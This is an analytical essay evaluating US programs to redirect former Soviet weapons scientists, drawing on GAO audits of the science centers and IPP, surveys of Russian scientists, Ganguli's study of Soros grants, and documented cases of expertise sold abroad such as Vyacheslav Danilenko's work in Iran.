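When GAO audited the science centers in 2001, Congress had appropriated $227 million for them since 1994. GAO visited nine institutes in Russia and Ukraine and reviewed 35 projects that had received $7.4 million from the United States. It found that the centers followed their own monitoring rules, but that the State Department didn't have complete information on how many senior weapons scientists there were or where they worked. The 9,700 the department had employed since 1994 could have been anywhere from 12 to 32 percent of the total.

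The State Department accepted this finding but replied that, according to anecdotal evidence, the United States and the other donors had together engaged about half of the senior scientists. The centers counted about 21,000 for all donors, which is between 28 and 70 percent of the total, depending on the estimate used. The department's claim is possible, but the records are not enough to confirm it.

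Even the scientists whom the centers reached often received little work. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects worked 100 days or fewer, and only 207 of more than 6,500 worked 200 days or more. The State Department said tracking what they did the rest of the time would be impractical, although it kept in touch with some current and past participants.

In its 2007 audit of IPP, GAO examined 207 of the program's 929 projects and found or reconstructed complete payment data for 97. Those 97 projects had paid 6,453 people, of whom 3,472, or 54 percent, had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. On a $1 million project to develop an accelerator, 66 of the 75 people paid had not claimed any. On 58 of the 97 projects, the share of people with weapons experience was below the Department of Energy's own 60 percent minimum.

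GAO also found in 2007 that 972 participants were born in 1970 or later, so they were at most 21 when the Soviet Union broke up. They received about $3.6 million of the $25.1 million paid on the 97 projects.

The Energy Department objected that its financial information on all projects showed that a majority of participants had weapons experience and that they had received most of the money. GAO could not check the claim about the majority and doubted that the department had analyzed all its records in the time it took to reply. The two sides' figures could both be correct, because GAO chose its projects by judgment rather than at random and warned that the results did not apply to the whole program. If just over 52 percent of the remaining participants had weapons experience, then so did a majority of all participants.

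GAO's own data support the department's second claim. The participants who had claimed no weapons experience received 40 percent of the pay, or about $2,900 each, while the others received about $5,000 each. IPP's targeting was poor when measured by pay, but not as poor as when measured by number of participants, as in the headline figure.

All of this rests on what scientists declared about themselves, and they could exaggerate a weapons background to qualify for a project or conceal one out of caution. The ISTC told GAO that the Russian government refused to provide résumés, and three American laboratory officials believed that Russian law forbade them to ask participants about their backgrounds. In 2005 Defense Department auditors reported that 90 percent of the people on a project to develop detectors for biological contamination lacked weapons experience. Officials at the responsible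 laboratory said that the auditors were "just plain wrong" and that the scientists had been told not to talk. GAO replied that nothing had stopped the project leader and other scientists from declaring a weapons background on their payment forms.

Other mistakes are harder to dispute. An official at one American laboratory was confident that a $250,000 project on microorganisms supported former biological weapons scientists. When GAO visited in July 2007, the Russian project leader said that neither he nor his institute had ever worked on such weapons, and the Energy Department canceled the project that month. Teams also changed after the department reviewed them. Of the 24 people paid to develop straw-fired boilers in Ukraine, only five were on the list the department had approved. The Russian search for useful biological compounds started with 27 names and eventually paid 152 people.

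The Energy Department did not collect lists of individual participants before 2000, and GAO had to exclude 54 projects because they were too old or lacked reliable data. GAO's findings on targeting therefore apply mostly to years when the Russian economy was recovering. Nobody can tell from these records who received IPP's money in the mid-1990s, when weapons scientists were going months without pay and a grant was most likely to matter.

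### Whether the projects created jobs

The Energy Department attributed its 2,790 jobs to 50 projects, and GAO reviewed 48 of them. The job count came from an annual survey in which American companies and foreign institutes reported jobs in good faith, and nobody audited their answers. An official at one large company said he calculated his figure by dividing the company's estimated spending at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by the average salary of an engineer in its Moscow office. The department also made an addition error when it totaled the survey, and the correct total was 2,780.

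GAO could not substantiate many of the jobs, and three of the claims it questioned were large.

| Jobs claimed | Project | What GAO learned |
|---|---|---|
| 510 | Thorium reactor fuel, at the Kurchatov Institute and elsewhere | A separate Energy Department contract had supported over 400 of them, and no more than 12 people still worked on it |
| 350 | Radioisotopes, at the Institute for Nuclear Research | No more than 160 people worked there on related commercial activities, most of them part-time |
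| 250 | Two projects with one American company, at two institutes | At the institute GAO visited, manufacturing had not started and no scientists had moved to it |

If all three claims were part of the official total, they made up 40 percent of it.

The Energy Department replied that the Institute for Nuclear Research had offered GAO further documents, including some on jobs at partner institutes, and that GAO had declined them. The department said it had since confirmed the original number. GAO answered that officials at the institute had denied being the source of the figure, and that the department had not shared its new evidence. GAO had good reason to distrust the figure, but without reviewing the documents on jobs at partner institutes, it could not rule out that those jobs existed.

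The two sides also disagreed about what should count as a job. Of the 2,790 jobs, 898 were part-time, and some of the people in them still worked at their old institutes. GAO thought "reemployed" implied that a scientist had left weapons work for good, while the department cared about whether the scientist had a tie to civilian work. If poverty makes a scientist dangerous, part-time work may be enough to help, but it doesn't take him out of a weapons institute.

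### Support for institutes that still did weapons work

Outside money for civilian work can free an institute's own money for weapons work, a problem known as fungibility. Paying scientists directly and capping overheads at 10 percent made it harder for a director to divert a science center grant. But if grants supplied part of his weapons designers' income, he could still keep more of them on the same budget.

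The size of this effect depends on how much of the budget came from abroad, and by 2007 the share was often small. IPP provided no more than 2 percent of the budget of the Kharkiv Institute of Physics and Technology. The nuclear design institute at Sarov, whose main task was to keep Russia's nuclear stockpile safe and reliable, had about 24,000 employees. IPP's whole appropriation for 2007 would have come to less than $1,200 for each of them. Such sums bought much more in the 1990s, so fungibility was probably most serious when the scientists were most in need.

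Whether it was harmful also depends on what the programs were for. Helms objected to paying people who were improving Russia's arsenal. But if the aim is to keep nuclear designs away from rogue actors, a designer who stays at a guarded Russian laboratory is a good outcome, even if he spends part of the year on warheads. The United States wanted Russia's weapons complex to shrink and its scientists to stay out of foreign hands, and a grant that helped with one goal could work against the other.

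GAO's stronger objection was that IPP, by helping weapons institutes replace retiring staff, could prolong the risk it was meant to reduce. Officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes GAO interviewed in 2007 said the program helped them hire and keep younger scientists. Many of these scientists might otherwise have emigrated to the United States or Western Europe, which was not the kind of brain drain that worried Western governments.

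The Energy Department replied that its rules did not exclude younger scientists, and that projects sometimes needed their help to succeed and thereby attract older weapons experts. Officials at its laboratories disagreed about age. One at Argonne thought it right to question the inclusion of anyone born after the mid-1960s, while one at Los Alamos wanted to engage people born in 1980 or later, who were 11 at most when the Soviet Union ended. Senior officials at Livermore argued that age was irrelevant because weapons expertise passes from one generation to the next. If so, young scientists at weapons institutes are a concern, and helping those institutes recruit more of them could add to the risk.

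The Energy Department said that only one of the institutes GAO had visited still did weapons work, but GAO said that more than one had told it they did. Biology was the most worrying field because Russia's intentions for the biological weapons program it had inherited were unclear. The subtitle of GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000) says that the American effort in this field "Offers Benefits, Poses New Risks".

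In early 2008, soon after GAO released its audit, leaders of a House committee also claimed that IPP had supported Russian institutes that were supplying equipment for Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant. GAO had made no such finding. The institutes had their own contracts with Iran, and the accusation was that American money helped Iran indirectly by strengthening them. Congress had barred IPP from funding any institute that the Energy Secretary found to have made contact with a country of concern about weapons of mass destruction, but a contract for a civilian power reactor does not clearly fall under that ban. To show that IPP had helped Iran, the committee would have needed evidence that the institutes could not have filled their orders without American grants.

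### When an institute no longer needed help

An institute graduates when a donor judges that it no longer needs redirection money. The State Department had criteria for this, such as whether an institute paid salaries regularly and attracted other funding. The Energy Department had none, and in 2007 it was supporting 35 IPP projects at 17 institutes that the State Department had already graduated. One was the Kurchatov Institute, a leading nuclear research center in Moscow. The State Department considered it graduated from fiscal year 2003, but the Energy Department later funded six new projects at the institute and a company that grew out of it.

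Most of what GAO heard in 2007 favored winding IPP down. Officials at 14 of the 22 institutes said that they paid salaries regularly, that their funding had increased and that there was little danger of scientists leaving for countries of concern. Five of the 14 American companies that GAO interviewed thought the program no longer served its purpose in Russia. Many institute officials also said that the program had been particularly helpful in the late 1990s.

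The Energy Department complained that GAO had asked institutes whether they would prefer a program without a nonproliferation aim, because scientists would naturally say yes. It also challenged GAO's description of a marble foyer and fine art collection at a Ukrainian institute, saying that a former member who had prospered in the West had paid for the renovation. GAO considered this irrelevant, but the department had a point, because a donated renovation does not show that an institute can pay its staff.

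In September 2007 Energy Department officials told GAO that IPP did not need an exit strategy. By November the department acknowledged in its formal reply that it should think further about having one, at least for Russia. It still rejected GAO's main recommendation, a full reassessment of the program, because it had already reviewed its work with weapons scientists in 2004 and 2006. GAO objected that those reviews had covered several programs together, including the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which had since closed. In a short reply to the same audit, the State Department agreed only that the two departments should coordinate their commercial projects better.

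The Energy Department also gave a stronger reason to continue. It accepted that the threat of mass migration had subsided but still worried about "targeted recruitment", in which a foreign buyer seeks out a particular expert. That danger could outlast the financial crisis, so an institute's ability to pay its staff does not fully show whether its scientists pose a risk. But small salary supplements for thousands of people seem unlikely to stop a buyer who wanted one of them. A program against targeted recruitment would first have to identify the people worth recruiting. The department began its first systematic analysis of risk at individual institutes only shortly before the audit, some 13 years after IPP started.

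### The agencies' own interests

Sharon Weiner argues that such failings arose because the institutional interests of the agencies running the American programs shaped what they did, often at the expense of preventing proliferation. Agencies tend to favor work that suits their existing missions and supports their own staff, and they are reluctant to close programs that bring in money.

IPP's records fit this argument well. The Energy Department's laboratories proposed the projects, supervised them and at first spent most of the money. Later, as Russia recovered, the department extended the program to Iraq and Libya. It also began using IPP to support the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, its initiative to expand civilian nuclear power worldwide, and dropped the requirement of an American industrial partner for those projects. A senior official told GAO in October 2006 that the department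 planned this work to maintain the program's relevance.

Some of these facts can be read more favorably to the programs. The State Department had asked for the work in Iraq and Libya, and GAO accepted that there might be sound security reasons for it. American laboratories were also useful in the early years because their scientists were among the few outsiders who could judge whether a Russian colleague knew anything dangerous. Weiner's argument explains why the programs gradually moved away from the people who posed the greatest risk, but it doesn't establish how many of those people the programs had already reached, or whether any of them would have sold what they knew.

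### What auditors could observe

Defense Department auditors carried out 84 audits of American-funded science center projects in 1999 and 2000, and technical experts accompanied them on 44. They compared timesheets with logbooks and research results. Some scientists had charged the hours in their project's budget rather than the hours they had worked, and the experts thought many had worked more than they claimed. At one Russian institute, scientists on two projects could not show that they had done the work they charged for, and the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute resolved the problem. In the worst violation the Ukrainian center reported, a man charged for days he spent in the hospital, and he paid the money back.

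Checks of this kind can establish with fair confidence that a scientist did civilian research and received his pay. In its 2001 testimony to the Senate, GAO attributed the difficulty of demonstrating more than that partly to Russian restrictions on access to relevant sites. Better access would still not have revealed the scientists' motives. Timesheets don't record the offers a scientist refused, or whether he refused them because of a grant, patriotism or fear of the security service.

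The audits also covered only participating institutes and people. If a scientist at a funded institute stayed in Russia and never dealt with a foreign government, auditors could not tell whether a similar scientist without a grant had behaved differently.

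## What surveys and comparisons of funded and unfunded scientists show

In 2002 and 2003, Deborah Yarsike Ball, the Livermore analyst, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes across Russia, about half of whom had received Western grants. They asked the scientists about their willingness to work in a rogue state and compared those with grants to those without. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), they call the Western programs an overall success but also report that a fifth of the scientists would consider such work.

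### Who answered and what they said

The State Department paid for the survey through its ISTC program to find out what its support for Russian science had achieved. The Ministry of Atomic Energy would not let the researchers into its institutes, so the sample left out the nuclear design laboratories at Sarov and Snezhinsk. Ball and Gerber instead surveyed scientists elsewhere whose fields could relate to weapons. Only some of these scientists had done weapons research, although their article's abstract calls the group "Russian WMD scientists".

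Half of the respondents had received a Western grant, 12 percent had applied for one and failed, and 38 percent had never applied. In her 2004 lecture at the Wilson Center, Ball said that 21 percent of the scientists were likely to consider moving to a state such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The figure was 12 percent for those with Western grants and 25 percent for those without, and she concluded that the programs work.

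A scientist who said yes was not offering to build a weapon, since work in his field could have meant either a weapons project or a civilian job such as teaching chemistry in Damascus.

Older scientists, women and people who lived in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Scientists who had done weapons research were as willing as the others. This last result would support applying the survey to weapons scientists in general, but the lecture summary does not give the number of respondents who had done such research. If only a few dozen had, the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

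Most respondents approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, and 61 percent said that Western grants had encouraged Russian scientists to do more work with non-military uses. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later article based on the same survey, reports that most scientists had come to accept competitive grants. Younger scientists were less likely than older ones to feel responsible to society for how others used their research. The dispute over IPP's younger participants overlooked the fact that younger scientists, though they knew less about weapons, were also the most open to going abroad.

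### How large the difference was

The percentages in Ball's lecture are slightly inconsistent. If 12 percent of one half of the sample and 25 percent of the other half would consider going, the share for the whole sample is 18.5 percent, not 21. The lecture summary doesn't explain the discrepancy, and the "one-fifth" in the article's abstract could be either figure rounded. Two guesses are that Ball quoted group figures adjusted statistically for age, sex and other traits, or that some respondents skipped a question.

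Grant holders were less willing to go whichever figure is right, but the discrepancy affects how much credit the grants could deserve. If 21 percent of the scientists overall and 12 percent of grant holders were willing, then 30 percent of those without grants were, a gap of 18 percentage points. If 21 percent overall and 25 percent of those without grants were willing, then 17 percent of grant holders were, a gap of only 8 points.

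The 13-point gap that Ball reported is unlikely to be due to chance alone. With about 300 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly six points either way, and probably somewhat wider in practice because colleagues at the same institute tend to have similar opinions. An 8-point gap could much more easily be due to chance.

### Whether the grants caused it

Scientists chose whether to apply for the grants that Ball and Gerber studied, and donors chose whom to fund, so the funded and unfunded groups may have differed before any money arrived. A physicist who applied to a Western donor probably already had foreign colleagues and could hope for a job in Europe or the United States that was far better than any in North Korea.

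The donors' own screening would have produced part of the gap between funded and unfunded scientists even if the money changed nobody's mind. Scientists at an institute with sensitive ties to Iran, for example, were less likely to get an American grant and probably more open to a job in Iran. The State Department also favored senior scientists, who tended to be older, and older scientists were less willing to go anyway. A statistical model can correct for age, sex and city, which a survey can record, but correcting for ambition or for how a scientist felt about the West before he applied is much harder.

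The 12 percent of scientists in the survey who applied for grants and failed, about 72 people, are the most useful group for separating these explanations, because they had wanted Western money too. If grants changed minds, these scientists should have been much more willing to go than the grant holders. If grants merely went to scientists who would have stayed home anyway, the failed applicants should have been as willing to go as the grant holders, provided they were the same kind of scientists.

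Ball's lecture combined the failed applicants with the people who had never applied, and the combined figure of 25 percent fits both explanations. The share of failed applicants willing to go could have been 25 percent, the same as for everyone else without a grant. It could also have been 12 percent, the same as for grant holders, if about 29 percent of those who never applied were willing to go. A separate figure for the 72 failed applicants would have helped, but its margin of error would have been about ten points. Failed applicants also differ from successful ones in relevant ways. Reviewers may have judged their science weaker, and weaker science would also have hurt their chances of a job in the West.

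Unlike Western grants, Russian grants did not make scientists less willing to work in a rogue state, according to a paper Ball and Gerber presented in February 2005 under the same title as the Wilson Center lecture. This casts some doubt on the premise that scientists would take such work out of financial desperation. If a scientist would go to Iran only because he could not feed his family, a Russian grant should have kept him home as well as a Western one, unless the Russian grants were much smaller.

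The result has two plausible explanations. A Western grant may have brought things that a Russian one did not, such as foreign collaborators, a reputation abroad and the prospect of another grant, all of which a scientist would lose by moving to North Korea. Or Western donors may simply have attracted scientists who already preferred the West. Selection by ability alone is a less likely explanation. If able scientists won grants of every kind and were also less tempted to leave, scientists with Russian grants should have been less willing to go too.

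The scientists may also not have answered frankly. If a scientist who depended on the ISTC knew that it was paying for the survey, he had an obvious reason not to say he might work for Iran. A scientist without a grant had less to lose by saying so, and might even have exaggerated, as institute directors sometimes seemed to do when they warned the West about their staff. Fear of the security service would have pushed both groups toward the safer answer, but only the grant holders also had funding to protect, so differences in candor alone could have widened the gap between the groups.

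Both of the survey's main results also supported the program that paid for it, since a high overall figure meant that the danger persisted and a low figure among grant holders meant that the grants worked. Ball's employer, Livermore, was one of the laboratories involved in American redirection work. This is no reason to think that she and Gerber misreported the data. They also acknowledged that until then they had seen no evidence that the programs were effective.

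### What scientists said and what they did

Telling a survey that you would consider working in North Korea is much easier than going. A scientist needed an offer and a way past his own security service, and he had to leave his family behind or persuade them to come. If 12 percent of the 22,704 people the ISTC paid in 2001 had been willing to consider such a move, that would have been about 2,700 people. Yet *Swords into Market Shares*, a study the National Academies published in 2000, says that few Russian weapons experts had sold their secrets by then, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories. Evidently, most of the people who told Ball and Gerber that they would consider going would never have gone.

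So if stated willingness halved, the danger could have fallen by more or less than half. The grants may have worked mainly on people who were toying with the idea and would have dropped it anyway, leaving the few who were serious. Or a modest grant may have persuaded those few to stay, in which case the benefit was larger than the survey suggests. A survey of 602 scientists cannot distinguish these cases, because actual sales are too rare to appear in a sample of that size.

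Averages are also a poor guide to this danger because they can hide a few exceptions. In its 1996 assessment of the ISTC, the National Research Council warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do damage without emigrating. Fuchs, a physicist, gave the Soviet Union details of the American atomic bomb while he worked at Los Alamos. He did it out of political conviction, so a research grant would not have stopped him.

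### The nuclear and missile cities

The Russian sociologist Valentin Tikhonov reached many of the people whom the Ministry of Atomic Energy had kept from Ball and Gerber. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reported that he could enter areas still closed to Western scholars. *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (Tikhonov 2001) presents his surveys of employees in five nuclear cities, including Sarov and Snezhinsk, and at three missile enterprises. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, commissioned the work.

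The nuclear cities were still poor almost a decade after the Soviet collapse, with more than 62 percent of employees earning less than $50 a month. One respondent did not care where the work was, since "I will be working, not robbing or killing."

| | Five nuclear cities | Three missile enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Had to take a second job | 58% | 28% |
| Reported worse conditions since 1992 | 89% | 67% |
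| Would like to work abroad or emigrate | 14% | 25% |
| Would go "any place at all" | 6% | not given |
| Would work in another country's military complex | not given | 21% |

The people in the nuclear cities were worse off than the missile workers by both measures of hardship, but fewer of them wanted to leave. If poverty were the main reason for wanting to leave, we would expect the opposite. Other differences may explain the result. Missile workers lived in or near open cities, where they had more chance to learn about jobs elsewhere. Nuclear workers lived in fenced-off cities and may have been more careful about what they told surveyors. Still, the figures suggest that salaries alone are a poor measure of the danger.

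The 21 percent of missile workers who would have joined another country's military complex are the most worrying group in either survey, because they were asked about weapons work rather than science in general, though the other country could have been China or France as well as North Korea. The 14 percent of nuclear workers who wanted to work abroad could also have had any country in mind, and they are a smaller share than the 21 percent of Ball's scientists who would consider a rogue state. This comparison is rough, because the two surveys asked different questions of different kinds of employees. It suggests that Ball and Gerber's overall figure might have been lower if the ministry had given them access, although one willing weapons designer would have mattered more than many willing chemists.

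Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal, the Carnegie specialists who wrote the introduction to Tikhonov's report, knew of only one attempt by a large group of missile experts to leave for a foreign weapons program, and had no concrete evidence of other departures. They also pointed out that an expert could stay at home and send what he knew by computer, fax or telephone. A survey question about emigration would miss anyone who preferred to do that.

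Tikhonov's published findings give some indication of how many weapons workers were tempted. They do not compare people with and without grants, so they cannot show whether redirection to civilian work made any difference.

### An emergency grant with a fixed cut-off

The best evidence that small payments could change what Soviet scientists did comes from a program that was not aimed at weapons experts. In December 1992 George Soros promised $100 million over two years to preserve Soviet science. His International Science Foundation began with emergency grants of $500, about a scientist's annual salary at the time. It paid them in 1993, within four months of announcing them and a year before the ISTC made its first grants.

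The foundation had no time to review proposals, so it gave the money to any applicant who had published at least three articles since 1988 in international or leading Soviet journals. Applicants also had to certify that they had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992, had not worked abroad for more than three months that year, and intended to spend most of 1993 on their research. Nobody checked what recipients did afterwards.

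In *Saving Soviet Science*, the economist Ganguli (2011) used this rule to estimate the grants' effects. She gives the example of two Moscow physicists of similar age and specialty who each published two articles in 1992. One qualified because of an earlier article in 1988, while the other did not because her earlier article came out in 1987. That one-year difference has almost nothing to do with their talent or their wish to leave Russia, so if the careers of many such pairs diverge after 1993, the grant is the likely reason. This method avoids a weakness in Ball and Gerber's comparison, in which the grant holders had competed for their money.

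The rule did not separate the groups perfectly. Many eligible scientists never applied, and errors in matching names and articles put some recipients on the wrong side of the line. Among scientists whose earliest counted article dated from 1987, 11 percent received a grant, compared with 26 percent of those with one from 1988. Ganguli therefore had to scale up the difference between the groups:

effect of a grant = difference in outcome ÷ difference in the share who received a grant

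For example, 55.4 percent of the scientists just above the cut-off were still publishing between 1998 and 2002, compared with 49.5 percent of those just below it, a difference of about 6 percentage points. If the grants alone caused this difference, and the share of scientists who received one was only 15 points higher above the cut-off, then a grant must have raised the chance of staying in science by about 40 points. Ganguli's full estimate, which used 2,602 scientists whose earliest counted articles dated from 1983 to 1991, was 41 points.

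| Outcome | Scientists just below the cut-off | Estimated effect of a $500 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Articles published, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 |
| Articles published, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9, less certain |
| Still publishing, 1994–1997 | 60% | +8 points, could be zero |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points |
| Moved abroad after 1993 | 10% | −12 points, could be zero |

The effect on publishing is the most convincing. Scientists who barely qualified for a grant more than doubled their output in the first four years. From 1994 to 2002, each additional article cost Soros about $100. As a check, Ganguli looked for a similar jump in later output at a cutoff of four articles, where scientists on both sides qualified for the grant, and found none.

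However, the method multiplies every small difference between the groups by about seven, including any that arose by chance. Simply comparing eligible with ineligible scientists among the 929 closest to the line, whether or not they received money, gives a 20 percent rise in articles per year, which is only weakly significant. This estimate should be lower than the other one, since most of the eligible scientists in it received nothing.

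The grants helped scientists stay in research, mainly outside Moscow, where there were fewer other jobs and donors. Most closed nuclear cities were even more isolated, so a small grant might have had a large effect there too, if weapons scientists responded as other scientists did.

The findings on emigration are much weaker. For the whole sample, the estimated fall was 12 percentage points, but the true effect could have been zero, and only 10 percent of the group just below the cut-off left at all. For Moscow alone, Ganguli found a statistically significant fall of 32 points. That figure is plausible only if at least 32 percent of the Moscow scientists affected by the cut-off would have emigrated without the grant, more than three times the rate in the group just below it. The grant may well have kept some people in Moscow, but the estimated size of the effect is unreliable.

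She recorded a scientist as having emigrated if he published an article with a foreign address, and as having left science if he stopped publishing. Her data therefore could not distinguish a physicist who stopped publishing because he had joined a secret laboratory in Iran from one who had opened a shop in Novosibirsk.

Another grant from the same foundation seems to have increased emigration. It gave $1,000 to the research teams of about 2,000 scientists whose articles had appeared in the most influential journals. Ganguli matched the team leaders with similar scientists who had scored slightly lower. Afterwards, the leaders published about 8 percent more but were 5.7 percentage points more likely to move abroad. She thinks the money kept them productive long enough for a foreign job to come up. The destinations she mentions are the United States, Israel and Europe, not rogue states.

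*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017), the version published in an economics journal, covers more than 28,000 grants. Its abstract repeats the findings that the grants doubled publications on the margin and kept scientists in research, but includes no claim about emigration. Marco Seeber and colleagues more recently studied researchers in the European Union and also found only a small effect on relocation, according to *Does a career grant actually stop brain drain?* (2026), a commentary on their work.

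Soros's rule required three articles in recognized journals, which favored scientists who published openly. A warhead designer at Arzamas-16 whose work was secret would have had trouble meeting it. Ganguli studied basic researchers, most of them probably in the Academy of Sciences, and almost half of her full sample lived in Moscow. Weapons designers went through the same financial crisis as these researchers, but they had far fewer civilian employers to choose from, and the security service watched them more closely.

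Ganguli's measure of success also differs from the goal of redirection. Soros wanted scientists to stay in science, but a donor worried about weapons might be just as content if a bomb designer became a banker, since he would have an income and his skills would slowly fade. Her results support the claim that money can change a needy scientist's career, but they provide little evidence about whether it changes his willingness to sell secrets.

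The State Department could have done a similar study of the ISTC by comparing funded teams with the teams behind the 61 acceptable proposals it could not fund in March 2001. The unfunded teams had also wanted grants and had passed the same review, so they would have been a better comparison group than scientists who never applied. The comparison would still have been imperfect, because the department preferred teams with more senior scientists and better research. The study could have compared how many scientists in each group still did weapons work or had heard from foreign buyers. It could not have measured sales directly, for the same reason that Ball and Gerber could not.

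### What scientists told an interviewer

Percentages of willing and unwilling scientists do not show how these people came to do weapons work or what they missed when the money stopped. For *Toxic Archipelago*, a Stimson Center study of the former Soviet chemical and biological weapons complexes, Smithson (1999) interviewed ISTC grant recipients and ISTC staff in Moscow. She also spent a day at a chemical weapons institute talking to scientists on ISTC projects. The people she met in Moscow asked her not to name them.

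Many of the scientists had not knowingly chosen weapons work. Recruiters had approached the best graduates with talk of high-level science and further study at leading universities. Two former biological weapons scientists said they did not know on their first day that they would be handling dangerous pathogens, and one was shocked to see the laboratory's sealed doors. The director of a biological institute told Smithson he worked for about two years before he realized his research was for weapons. When the authorities told him what the work was for, the KGB forbade him to attend scientific conferences abroad. An ISTC staff member said that people could refuse to work at such institutes, or leave them, but that their careers suffered.

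These accounts suggest one reason Western grants might matter more than Russian ones. An ISTC project with a Western collaborator gave a scientist whom the KGB had cut off from foreign colleagues part of the career he had originally wanted. He might have valued that more than the $20-a-day salary supplement. If so, the foreign contact was a useful part of redirection too, and a scheme that paid scientists well but left them isolated might achieve less.

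Loss of status was part of the hardship. Scientists at the weapons institutes had earned about 25 percent more than the average Soviet worker, and those who handled dangerous pathogens earned roughly double. They had better shops and health care, and many took long vacations at exclusive resorts. An ISTC staff member who had watched conditions worsen from 1992 told Smithson that outsiders did not appreciate "how much these scientists have suffered, how people can be corrupt". A survey limited to pay would miss whether a poor scientist also felt humiliated, which may make him readier to listen to a foreign government that treats him as important.

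Smithson's sources had their own interests. The ISTC arranged her meetings with the biological weapons experts, all of whom had received its grants, and several of the people she quotes worked for the center. Scientists who had been refused grants, or who had accepted work from a foreign government, would have been much harder for her to find.

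## Documented cases of weapons expertise offered, sold or taught

Documented cases show what people did, rather than what scientists told surveys they would consider. Weapons expertise could leave the former Soviet Union in five ways. A scientist could take a job abroad, make a short visit, teach foreign students or advise a foreign program from home, or his government could approve or tolerate a transfer. The difference matters because a grant can influence only decisions that the scientist makes himself.

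### Experts who left or tried to leave

The largest known attempt to leave involved engineers from the Makeyev design bureau, which worked on submarine-launched missiles. Russian police stopped more than 60 people in Moscow as they prepared to fly to North Korea. StrategyPage's *Korea* (2000), a brief item on a military news site, dates this to October 1992. IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles*, a reprint of a Washington Post article, dates it to the summer of 1993. It also includes family members in the total, so there were fewer than 60 engineers. Business Insider's *Russian scientists in the 90s may have given North Korea its newest missile designs* summarizes the same article but gives 1992. The accounts probably describe one event, since the Carnegie specialists who introduced Tikhonov's surveys knew of only one such attempt by a large group.

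According to the Post, the engineers had already tried civilian work. Their joint venture with American investors to turn their missiles into space rockets was struggling when they decided to go to Pyongyang as consultants. The Post argued that Makeyev designs eventually reached North Korea anyway, though it called the evidence partly circumstantial.

Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the bioweapons institute at Obolensk, was desperate for work when he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992. In May 1993 he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a republic within Russia. He reportedly received no answer to either. Issues in Science and Technology takes the story from his memoir, a fairly good source because he had little reason to invent something so embarrassing. His is the clearest case of an expert seeking a buyer out of need, but neither China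 nor Kalmykia was a rogue actor.

Other biologists did leave. Andrew Weber, a Pentagon adviser, said that about 300 former bioweapons scientists from Biopreparat had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. That was roughly 3 percent of Biopreparat's 9,000 scientists and engineers. Nobody knew how many of the 300 had gone to countries suspected of developing biological weapons, so the figure counts known emigrants, not sales of expertise.

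In December 1998 the New York Times reported that Iran had offered former bioweapons scientists in Russia, Kazakhstan and Moldova as much as $5,000 a month, about what an ISTC participant could earn in a year. Iranian delegations usually proposed scientific exchanges or business, but two Russians said their visitors had explicitly asked for help with biological weapons. The Iranians were especially interested in genetic engineering and in microbes that destroy crops. Valeriy Lipkin, the deputy director of an institute of bioorganic chemistry, said his institute turned down an Iranian approach in 1997.

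Most of the scientists refused, and it is uncertain how many accepted. Issues in Science and Technology, citing the newspaper, reports that at least five Russians had gone to work in Iran. Glenn Schweitzer, the former ISTC director, describes what appears to be the same investigation in his National Academies study, but he writes that two scientists knew a half-dozen colleagues who had traveled there, which may involve much less than working there. Both accounts rely on what scientists said about unnamed colleagues, and neither establishes what those colleagues told the Iranians.

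In January 1999 the National Council of Resistance, an Iranian opposition group, claimed that Iran had signed up several Russian scientists, some on one-year contracts. The group wanted to discredit the Iranian government, so its claim only weakly supports the newspaper's account.

### Vyacheslav Danilenko's work in Iran

The most detailed and most disputed case concerns Iran. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA (2011) reported "strong indications" that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop a system for setting off high explosives at many points at once, and instruments for measuring the result. In an implosion bomb, such a system makes the explosive compress the nuclear core evenly.

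The agency did not name the expert, but it had confirmed through three routes, including the man himself, that he was in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. He was ostensibly there to help produce nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that explosions can create from carbon, and he also lectured on the physics of explosions.

*ISIS Analysis of IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Brannan and colleagues, 2011), from the American Institute for Science and International Security, identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko. He had worked for three decades at the Chelyabinsk-70 nuclear design laboratory. Around the time the Soviet Union broke up, he moved to Ukraine and founded a nanodiamond company in Kyiv.

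By the mid-1990s Danilenko was in financial trouble. In mid-1995 he contacted the Iranian embassy and offered his knowledge of nanodiamonds. At the end of that year he heard from Seyed Abbas Shahmoradi, the head of Iran's Physics Research Center, and signed a contract with him. Albright and colleagues believe that Shahmoradi was running secret nuclear weapons work and wanted Danilenko's help with it. They do not report what he was paid.

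Danilenko denied helping Iran build nuclear weapons. He told the agency that he had given lectures and built a cylinder for test explosions, which was not designed for the spherical charges a bomb requires. But he said he could not rule out that Iran had used his information for other purposes.

Danilenko's critics and defenders disagree about whether he worked on weapons. *IAEA's 'Soviet Nuclear Scientist' Never Worked on Weapons* (Global Issues, 2011) presents him as a nanodiamond specialist who went to Iran to help start an industry. Gorwitz, in *Vyacheslav Danilenko*, replies that Danilenko belonged to a group at Chelyabinsk-70 that studied explosions and shock waves for weapons design. Danilenko dated his early diamond research to 1960–1963 and has not said what else he did there. Gorwitz infers from the group's publications that he probably took part in weapons-related studies. The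 inference is reasonable, but it concerns what Danilenko knew, and Gorwitz concedes that open sources do not show how much he shared.

They also disagree about the evidence from Iran. One member state gave the agency information about a 2003 Iranian explosives experiment, in which the measurement method closely resembled one in a paper by Danilenko. Global Issues' *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery* (2014) points out that a paper he co-authored on such methods in 1992 was available online, so a forger could have copied it to implicate him. Copying would explain the resemblance, but the paper's availability is not evidence that anyone copied it. The agency judged its information on Iran credible overall because several independent sources agreed.

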